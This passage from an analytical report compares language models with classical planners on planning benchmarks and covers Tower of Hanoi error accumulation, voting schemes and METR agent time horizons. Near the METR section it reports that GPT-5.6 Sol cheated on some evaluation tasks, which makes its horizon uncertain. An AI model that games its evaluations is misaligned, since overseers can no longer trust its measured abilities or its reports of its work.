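| Blocksworld | 21 → 12 | 21 → 28 | 19 → 3 |
| Miconic | 35 → 28 | 23 → 9 | 27 → 14 |
| Rovers | 14 → 10 | 6 → 8 | 9 → 5 |
| Total | 205 → 152 | 155 → 146 | 157 → 93 |

With random names, GPT-5 solves about three quarters as many tasks as it does with the original names. The drop is smallest in Childsnack and Spanner, where a simple rule is enough and the model can work it out from the actions. In Sokoban and Floortile, it loses more than half of its successes. Earlier models did far worse on renamed tasks, often scoring close to zero, which led many researchers to conclude that the models were recalling plans from their training text. GPT-5 produced 152 valid plans for new tasks with random names, which recall alone can't easily explain.

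With renaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro solves 32 fewer tasks in four domains and 23 more in the other four. Corrêa and colleagues single it out as robust to renaming because its total drops by only nine. Even if every outcome were a coin toss, two runs over 45 tasks would typically differ by only about five, so the losses in Childsnack and Miconic are too large to be chance. The gains may be partly luck, and may also come from longer reasoning, because Gemini used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks it solved.

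Renaming can also lower performance by making a task harder to read and copy. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed an increasing share of the predicates, the words that describe states, in small Blocksworld problems. The share of valid plans from Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, fell from 67.5% with the normal names to 40% with all of them replaced. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions that were impossible at that point in the plan, even though every problem could be solved in 12 steps or fewer.

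### Totals and the shape of failure

A solver that scores 28 out of 45 could have failed at a sharp cut-off or intermittently. In Blocksworld, LAMA solved 28 tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 28 on the renamed version. One of them could have solved the 28 smallest tasks and the other 28 scattered across all sizes. The total also depends on the mix of sizes. According to *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026), the competition's test set has 30 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard tasks per domain. If a new set keeps those proportions, any solver whose limit lies in a gap between the medium and hard sizes will score two thirds, whether it fails abruptly or gradually.

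Corrêa and colleagues don't report success by problem size, and they say they will release their data only once the paper is accepted. A few of their results still hint at whether the contrast holds. If two solvers had sharp cut-offs on the same scale of difficulty, the one with the lower cut-off would never solve a task that the other failed. But GPT-5 and LAMA each solved ten Floortile tasks, and only seven were the same. Either at least one of them fails intermittently, or different features make a task hard for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed at least seven Blocksworld tasks under their normal names that it could solve after renaming, so a failure doesn't always mark a fixed limit.

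*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of how failures set in as tasks get harder. LAMA and Claude Haiku 4.5 were each given 180 seconds per task on 102 older Blocksworld competition tasks, in rough order of difficulty. LAMA solved all of the first 70 tasks, 7 of the next 10, 7 of the 10 after that, 3 of the next 10 and neither of the last two. This is a zone of intermittent failure, in the same domain where LAMA had clean cut-offs in the tests by Bohnet and colleagues. Those tests enlarged one type of problem step by step, while competition tasks of similar size vary more in difficulty. The contrast between search and language models therefore comes partly from the choice of test set.

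Haiku's zone of intermittent failure remains wider than LAMA's, covering most of the test rather than roughly the last third. Haiku's success began to decline between tasks 20 and 30, but it still found a valid plan for task 100.

When Haiku wrote an invalid plan in this study, the software discarded it and asked again from scratch until the time ran out. The median number of attempts was two on the tasks it eventually solved and 15 on the tasks it never solved. If Haiku had a 20% chance of success per attempt, it would fail 15 times in a row only 3.5% of the time, so its chance on most of the unsolved tasks was probably lower than that. Its mixed record therefore seems to come mainly from differences between problems, as with the imaginary Solver B. The low randomness setting may have contributed by making the attempts similar to each other.

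But these limits also depend on the procedure the model follows. In a second set-up, Haiku took one action at a time in a simulator and saw the resulting state. It solved 68 tasks this way, against 65 with complete plans, but many of the failures were on different tasks. The published counts imply that, of the 87 tasks that LAMA solved, Haiku failed 24 when writing complete plans and solved 15 of those 24 in the simulator. In the simulator it also failed 14 of the 87 that it had solved with complete plans.

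### GPT-5.2's perfect score

The most lopsided result in favour of a language model comes from Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-LLM*. They gave GPT-5.2 and two classical planners 48 problems in Blocksworld and 48 in Grippers, a variant of Gripper, with a limit of 300 seconds:

| Solver | Blocksworld (of 48) | Grippers (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 48 |
| OPTIC | 22 | 31 |
| Fast Downward | 13 | 7 |

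Fan and colleagues say they chose very complex problems to stress classical planners, so the results can't show how the solvers compare on typical tasks. The paper also doesn't give the sizes of the problems or say which search Fast Downward used. The choice of search matters a great deal, because Fast Downward can run anything from LAMA's greedy search to A* with an optimal heuristic. In *LeanPlan* (2026), optimal planners solved between 6 and 20 of 90 Blocksworld tasks from the 2023 competition, or 22% at best. LAMA solved 62% of the similar tasks that Corrêa and colleagues generated. A score of 7 out of 48 in Grippers looks more like optimal search than greedy search, because carrying the balls across in any order gives a valid plan.

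The running times are also odd. Fast Downward averaged 218.4 seconds in Blocksworld. If its 35 failures took 300 seconds each and its 13 successes took no time, the average would be 218.8. The same calculation for Grippers gives 256.3, and the reported average is 255.8. So the planner seems to have solved each problem either almost instantly or not at all. If the time grew fourfold with each added block, it would rise from one second to 300 in about four blocks, so a series whose problem sizes increase in small steps should include some intermediate times. Perhaps the sizes jump, or the planner stopped for some reason other than the gradual growth of search.

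GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems, so its limit is also unknown. Even on problems just like these, a model that solves 94% of them would get 48 in a row right about one time in 20. The settings for commercial models allowed up to five retries, and the paper doesn't say whether these followed invalid plans or only failed connections. Other models do much worse on direct planning in Blocksworld. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026), the success rates of all the models tested had fallen to 20% or lower by 30 blocks.

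### What a plan costs

Corrêa and colleagues spent about $100 on GPT-5 and $9 on DeepSeek R1. If those sums cover both the original and renamed tasks, the cost per attempt was about 14 cents with GPT-5 and 1.3 cents with R1, and the cost per valid plan was 28 cents with GPT-5 and 3.7 cents with R1.

LAMA used a single processor core. At an assumed price of five cents per core-hour, a full 30-minute run would cost 2.5 cents, which is less than a fifth of the cost of a GPT-5 attempt but more than that of an R1 attempt. A run that found a plan in one second would cost about a ten-thousandth as much as a GPT-5 attempt. The difference in cost matters least on the hardest tasks, where LAMA may run out of time without finding a plan.

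Corrêa and colleagues call language models orders of magnitude less efficient, and the hardware gap is large. They cite an estimate that R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, compared with LAMA's 8 GiB of ordinary memory. But a provider shares that hardware among many users, so the memory figures overstate the difference per plan. Prices are also an imperfect measure, because providers choose what to charge.

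Using more tokens doesn't reliably produce more plans. In the tests by Göbel and colleagues, Haiku used about 45,000 tokens per solved task when it wrote complete plans and 255,000 in the simulator. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that elaborate prompting methods used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request, with no clear gain.

### Newer models

There are few direct planning results on competition tasks for models from the second half of 2026. Researchers now more often ask such models to write something reusable. In *LeanPlan*, GPT-5.6 Sol writes heuristics for a search program, and in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) it writes general plans meant to solve every task in a domain.

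*Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026) tested direct planning by asking seven models for the shortest complete plan, without tools and with three attempts at each board. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each wrote 960 plans for the main test without an error. They reliably found a solution but often not the shortest one, and their plans were 8 to 13 moves too long on average. Haiku 4.5 scored 97% on execution but only 58% on coordination.

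New models plan better in some domains than in others. In *MindTopo* (2026), a set of puzzles about spatial relations such as enclosure, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% on questions about the relations and 60% when it had to plan actions that used them. Neither *MindTopo* nor the sliding puzzles give the 50% size for the strongest models. Finding it for the sliding puzzles would require boards hard enough to make GPT-6 Astra fail.

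## Tower of Hanoi: a collapse and what explains it

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Each move takes the top disk from one peg and puts it on another, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the upper *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Each added disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

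Anyone who knows this method doesn't need to search and only has to write out the moves correctly. The puzzle also has a single starting position for each number of disks, so a model that solves eight disks on one attempt and fails on the next has failed on the same problem it solved before. In Blocksworld, such a failure could be due to the second problem being harder.

### The Apple study

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others to argue that reasoning models break down beyond a certain complexity. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, all from early 2025. They later revised the paper in response to critics.

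| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move *n* disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty cell | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | roughly proportional to *n* |
| Blocks World | merge two stacks of blocks into one in a set order | roughly proportional to *n* |

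Each model made 25 attempts at every size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator replayed the moves and accepted a solution of any length if it broke no rules and reached the goal.

On small puzzles, the versions of the models that answer without reasoning first did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both scored zero on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and practically none at nine. With only about 25 attempts, the true success rate at eight disks could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 40%.

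The models' reasoning tokens rose with the size of the puzzle, then fell as the models approached the collapse, although most attempts ended well short of the token limit. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. The first mistakes came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks (or near move 50, according to another passage of the paper) and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. Adding the solution method to the prompt hardly changed the results. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack general reasoning ability and cannot reliably carry out an algorithm even when given one.

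### The dispute over the test

In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (10 June 2025), Lawsen argued that the models had too little room to write out their answers, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the models could handle large towers when asked to write a program.

The argument that the models ran out of room has not held up well. The first version of the comment assumed that a model rewrites its whole list of moves at every step, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. In the revised version, Lawsen accepted that models don't do this and corrected a mistake in the number of tokens per move. At about ten tokens per move, the list takes about 2,550 tokens for eight disks and about 41,000 for 12, which is still within the limit.

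Lawsen then argued that models choose to stop early, citing an output in which a model stopped "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues answered that models make their first wrong move well before the list gets long, and they dropped all towers with more than 12 disks. A model that only stopped early would leave an incomplete list with no invalid moves. But a model that skipped some moves might break a rule at the gap, so early errors don't completely rule out abbreviation.

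In a replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position with each request. The model made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks and still failed at around eight, so long answers can't be the whole explanation. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble from four disks on. They usually made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

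Lawsen was right that the original study counted failures on unsolvable River Crossing puzzles against the models. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The revised study keeps only the cases with up to five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues maintain that their conclusion still holds, because most models already collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes just 11 moves.

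But that collapse was not a fixed limit of reasoning models. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-person boats, which can get at most three pairs across, or with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. Difficulty depended more on how tight the constraints were than on the number of objects, as with the fuel limits in NoMystery.

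Lawsen asked several models to write a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a firm estimate. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the algorithm is well known and that writing a program doesn't show whether a model can carry out the steps itself. They compared it to using software in an exam on integration by hand. Both sides have a point, since the two tests measure different things. A correct program shows that the model can state the method, perhaps from memory, but a computer then makes the 32,767 moves without error. The contrast suggests that the models failed more at carrying out the method than at finding it.

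Claude Opus wrote most of the comment, and RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* at first presented it as Anthropic's own rebuttal. Lawsen later said he had intended it as "obvious satire". According to a passage that Kellogg (2025) quotes, he realised "I'd messed up" when a researcher told him that conference submissions of about this quality were common. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the comment an "error-ridden joke" and wrote that Apple's conclusions still looked basically correct. Lawsen's intentions don't affect whether his arguments are sound, though, and the one about River Crossing led Apple to change its study.

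### How a steady error rate produces a cliff

A much simpler explanation for the collapse is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability *r*, given that all earlier moves were right, it solves *n* disks with probability

*r* to the power (2ⁿ − 1)

For *r* = 0.999, or one mistake per thousand moves, this gives:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution | Average number of correct moves before the first error |
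|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 119 |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 225 |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 400 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 640 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% | 870 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 982 |

This is the steady exponential decline from the beginning of the report when success is plotted against moves, with a transition width of 2.4 times the 50% size. The same decline looks like a cliff when plotted against disks. Success falls from 84% at about 7.5 disks to 50% at 9.4 and 16% at 10.8, so the transition width is 3.4 disks, or about a third of the 50% size.

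The width is 3.4 disks for any small error rate, because the 16% point always has about 10.5 times as many moves as the 84% point, or 3.4 doublings. Reducing the error rate tenfold moves the whole curve 3.3 disks to the right. With one mistake per 100,000 moves, the 50% size is 16 disks, and the width is only about a fifth of that. A better model therefore seems to have a sharper limit, even though its errors follow the same rule. The arithmetic is much like that of a search program with a time limit, because the number of moves grows exponentially while the error rate stays fixed, just as the program's work grows exponentially while its time limit stays fixed.

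The last column of the table shows how much of the sharp drop comes from scoring. Between seven and 12 disks, the chance of a perfect solution falls from 88% to 2%, but the average number of correct moves before the first error rises from 119 to 982. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes a similar argument about abilities reported to appear suddenly as language models get larger. It shows that many of these jumps depend on all-or-nothing measures, such as whether every digit of a sum is right. With partial credit for nearly correct answers in arithmetic, the same models improved smoothly as size increased. In Tower of Hanoi, the problem grows instead of the model, but all-or-nothing scoring sharpens the curve in the same way.

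Utsho and colleagues state the same formula for Tower of Hanoi. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies it with a 5% error rate and calls the puzzle effectively unsolvable from five disks on, but at that rate the formula still gives a 20% chance of success at five disks and 4% at six. The actual success rate can also be higher than the formula gives. If errors cluster in a few attempts, more of the other attempts will be perfect than the average error rate suggests. The paper treats the formula's result as an upper bound because one error can make the next more likely, but the first error already ruins the attempt.

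### Where the formula fits and where it fails

R1's results around the collapse are roughly what the formula predicts. Its 18.2% success rate at eight disks implies an error rate of 0.67% per move. At that error rate, it would succeed 43% of the time at seven disks and 3% at nine. With a 3% success rate, the chance of failing 25 times in a row is about four in ten, so the same error rate is enough to explain R1's score of zero at nine disks.

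The positions of the first errors fit the formula less well. If half of the attempts at eight disks have gone wrong by move 40, the error rate is about 1.7% per move. At that rate a model would solve only 58% of five-disk puzzles, but Claude solved nearly all of them. The formula also implies that once there are enough disks that nearly every attempt fails, the first error should come at about the same move however many disks are added. But Claude sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks and failed before move 50 with 12. Its reliability per move therefore seems to vary with the size of the puzzle. This decline would still show up in a score with partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain all of the collapse.

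The formula doesn't include the shrinking reasoning effort either. A model that writes less reasoning per move may well make more mistakes per move, which would steepen the decline. Shojaee and colleagues show that the two changes occur at about the same puzzle size, but not that one causes the other.

The formula also doesn't explain differences between puzzles. Claude could write out the 31 moves for five disks but typically made its first River Crossing error at move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the training text contained fewer examples of River Crossing. River Crossing moves are also harder to check, because each check has to cover everyone in the boat and on both banks.

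Shojaee and colleagues offer two further experiments as evidence that the collapse is more than a build-up of random slips. In one, they ran R1 at temperature zero, so that it always chose the most probable token, and it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This is weak evidence, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same puzzle can only score 0% or 100% at each size, which would make even a gradual decline look like a sudden drop. The most probable token can also be wrong, so small errors can accumulate without random sampling.

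In the other experiment, the researchers supplied the algorithm. If the models already know the method and make mistakes carrying it out, giving it to them again shouldn't help much, so the Tower of Hanoi result is what we would expect from the formula. The researchers repeated the test on Checker Jumping to rule out familiarity as the reason. But the algorithm they supplied there tries possible moves and backtracks when it gets stuck. It doesn't indicate which move is right, so the model still had to search.

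Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran a cleaner experiment that kept the number of disks at ten. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 for only the first *c* moves, usually with 200 attempts at each length. They labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and supplied a rule that gives the disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew, so the collapse doesn't require more disks or a failure to find the method.

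Raju and Netrapalli also report that a constant, independent error rate per token does not fit their data well. In their model, small errors in attention, the mechanism that looks up earlier tokens, add up over the text until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. One parameter sets the noise level and another, *q*, the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. For *q* = 2, their formula reduces to

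success = 1 − 2^(−(*C* / *c*)²)

where *C* is the length at which success is 50%. At half that length, success is 94%, compared with 71% for a constant error rate. At twice that length, it is 16% compared with 25%. The transition width is 1.4 times the 50% size instead of 2.4. If the same curve held for towers of different heights, the fall would take 1.7 disks instead of 3.4, which is closer to the cliff that Apple reported. A good fit doesn't confirm the mechanism, however. Raju and Netrapalli found that a different assumption about how the errors add up fits about equally well.

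### A million moves without an error

If isolated slips are the main problem, correcting each one before the next move should prevent the collapse. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, getting all 1,048,575 moves right.

MAKER uses a separate call to a language model for every move. The model receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but none of the earlier history, and returns the next move and the new position. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, because they estimated it would be the cheapest of the commercial models for the whole task.

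The system asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose there is only one plausible wrong answer and each vote is right with probability *p*. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror image in which each vote is reversed and the wrong answer wins. The mirror image has *k* more wrong votes than right ones, so it is less likely by a factor of ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ. The right answer therefore wins with probability

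1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect solution. For 20 disks:

| Reliability of one vote | k = 1 (no voting) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 0% | 0% | 34% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a margin of *k* = 3. Each move takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes on average, so at 99.9% reliability (*p* = 0.999) the whole solution takes about 3.2 million valid votes. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. At the same reliability, *k* = 4 would be enough for 30 disks, which take about a billion moves.

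The scheme depends on each call producing few moves, because two calls would rarely agree on a long list. By the cost formula of Meyerson and colleagues, having each call produce 10,000 moves would make the solution about 22,000 times as expensive at 99.9% reliability.

Voting also requires that errors on the same move be mostly independent. In two test runs on 10,000 random moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong in both. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced such shared errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The model was wrong in about one in a thousand short answers, but in about one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens.

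When Meyerson and colleagues tested single moves, the error rate stayed about the same as they added disks. The collapse on taller towers must therefore come from the number of moves or from the growing text that a model has to work with. But MAKER received the strategy and the exact position at each step, so its success doesn't show that a model could have planned the solution. It also used a different model from those in the Apple study, so it remains unclear how much of their collapse was due to accumulated errors.

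### Moves that voting can't correct

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) compared making one call per move with writing the whole solution in a single response, using the same models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2, and supplying the strategy in every case. Making one call per move generally worked better. With up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was no higher than 8% on any single Tower of Hanoi move, which explains why voting works so well on this puzzle.

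In Checker Jumping, most moves had error rates near zero, but a few went wrong more than half the time. With 12 checkers of each colour, the solution has only 168 moves, yet o4-mini with voting solved it in 16% of attempts. These failures happened because o4-mini tended to leave out a checker from a long row of identical symbols when it wrote out the new position. In Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes the position easier to copy. The hard moves differed from model to model, so they don't seem to be intrinsic to the puzzle.

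A constant error rate describes such a solver poorly, because one move that it often gets wrong can matter more than a million easy ones. Voting on every move can turn a gradual decline into a sharp cut-off at the size where the model's accuracy on its worst move drops below 50%. With a margin of ten votes, a move that the model gets right 60% of the time comes out right 98% of the time, but one that it gets right 40% of the time comes out right only 2% of the time. In Checker Jumping, o4-mini's success rate with voting fell from 76% to 16% when Pushkin and Abbé increased the number of checkers of each colour from 11 to 12.

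They got past this point by giving the model context back. When the votes on a move disagree, their system asks for eight moves in a row, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and counts which move these longer answers imply at the disputed step. A model that gets a move wrong in isolation often gets it right as part of a sequence. The method raised o4-mini's success rate to 56% with 12 checkers of each colour and 76% with 13. The larger puzzle took about seven million tokens per solution, or about 36,000 for each of its 195 moves.

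## Agents on longer tasks: reading the shape of decline

A Tower of Hanoi solution has a known number of moves, so a tester can compare a model's results directly with the formula for accumulating errors. Tasks such as fixing a bug or training a small neural network have no known number of steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their length by the time a skilled person needs and plots the success of AI agents against it. An agent here is a language model with access to tools. It repeatedly runs a command, sees the result and chooses its next action until it declares the task finished. Researchers disagree about whether METR's curves show that the risk of failure stays constant, falls or rises as a task goes on, and the curves alone aren't enough to determine which is right.

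### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. Another, which takes a person 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how to convert data between two formats and write a program that does it. The longest task takes a person 30 hours.

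METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time. Each agent then made about eight attempts at every task, and METR fitted an S-curve to its results:

success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is *h* / 4^(1/β). For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

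GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. A forum comment by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's 80% figure as 25 minutes. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.8 and the following curve:

| Human time | Success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 24 hours | 13% |

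On this curve, success falls from 84% at 18 minutes to 16% at about 17.5 hours. The gap between those two times is 7.5 times the task length at which success is 50%. The equivalent ratio is 2.4 for a constant error rate and at most 1.1 for Gemini 3 Pro in Blocksworld. METR's charts show a compact S only because their time axis is logarithmic.

Much of that width comes from differences between tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, just six runs would be enough to give mixed results on all but 3% of them. GPT-5 is therefore closer to the imaginary Solver B, which always solves some problems and never solves others, than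 to the coin-tossing Solver A.

### The longest horizons are the least certain

Horizons have grown quickly. Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by March 2026. In November, METR published an update with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

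The margins of error have grown as well. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the suite has few very long tasks, and the human times for these are more often guesses. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it used until then. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five of that suite's 228 tasks that take a person 16 hours or more. When a model's 50% horizon is near the top of the suite's range of task lengths, nearly all the data lie on the part of the curve above 50% success, and the rest of the curve is extrapolated.

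Cheating also makes GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon uncertain, because the model cheated on some tasks and the estimate depends on how METR scores those runs. Metavert reports a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. The title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

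Errors in the human times also shift the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

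Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates the shape of this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A success curve can be flat over part of its range because the tasks there are about equally hard.

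### Constant hazard

Engineers and doctors describe survival with a *hazard*, the rate at which things that have lasted until a given moment fail at that moment. For an agent, the hazard is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given that the attempt is still on course. The length of a stretch is measured by how long a person would take to do it, because agents usually work several times faster than people.

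Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard is constant, which gives each agent a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is the compounding formula from Tower of Hanoi, with minutes in place of moves. Ord saw the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

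A constant-hazard model has one parameter per agent, while METR's curve has two, and Ord judged that the simpler model fitted about as well. Under a constant hazard, an agent with an 80% success rate at one task length has a success rate of 0.8³, or about 51%, at three times that length, so its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But the ratios that Kwa and colleagues found, from a quarter to a sixth, are all below a third. This consistent gap suggests that success declines more gradually with task length than a constant hazard allows.

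Transcripts from the same study also suggest that failures are not simply isolated fatal mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1. The agent gave up too early in 16 of them and kept repeating a failed action in only two. GPT-4, an older model, repeated failed actions in 12 of 31 failed runs. An agent can recover from a mistake if it notices that a command failed and tries something else, so its hazard depends on both how often it makes mistakes and how well it recovers from them.

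The compounding formula is easiest to justify for a string of separate problems, but METR doesn't count such a string as a long task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. Its long tasks are supposed to be coherent projects, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals new problems.

### Falling hazard

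In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis. With a 50% horizon of *h*, it has the form

success = 2^(−(*t* / *h*)^*k*)

The shape parameter *k* determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, rises if *k* is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out, and falls if *k* is below 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reported in February that the estimates of *k* for all the models were below 1 and clustered around 0.6. He therefore gave up the assumption that the hazard is constant.

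With a 50% horizon of two hours, the two shapes give these success rates:

| Human time | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.4% | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 92% | 82% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

An agent with the falling hazard is better at long tasks and worse at short ones than an agent with the constant hazard. The difference is largest where a user wants high reliability. The 99% horizon is 1 minute 44 seconds under the constant hazard and about six seconds under the falling hazard.

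People had an even lower shape parameter, about 0.37. Ord took this as a sign of an important gap between people and agents, because people would do better on very long tasks than agents with the same 50% horizon.

METR's S-curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull curve. The two curves are nearly the same in the middle, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the S-curve's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but he concludes that the 99% horizon is deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. A reliable estimate would need many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks could also distort it badly, since one faulty task in a hundred would account for all of the permitted 1% of failures.

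### One curve, several possible hazards

All these fits treat a two-hour task and a four-hour task as if the second were the first continued for longer. They are different tasks, though, and some are harder than others of the same length. Suppose that at every length half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent's hazard is constant in both groups, with a half-life of 8 hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones:

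| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% |

The hazard doesn't fall on any task, although it appears to if you look only at the last column. Success there drops by 27% over the first half hour, from 100% to 73%, by 20% over the next half hour, and by less than 5% between four hours and four and a half. The drops shrink because hard tasks contribute most of the early failures, and at longer lengths nearly all the remaining successes come from easy tasks, where the hazard was low from the start.

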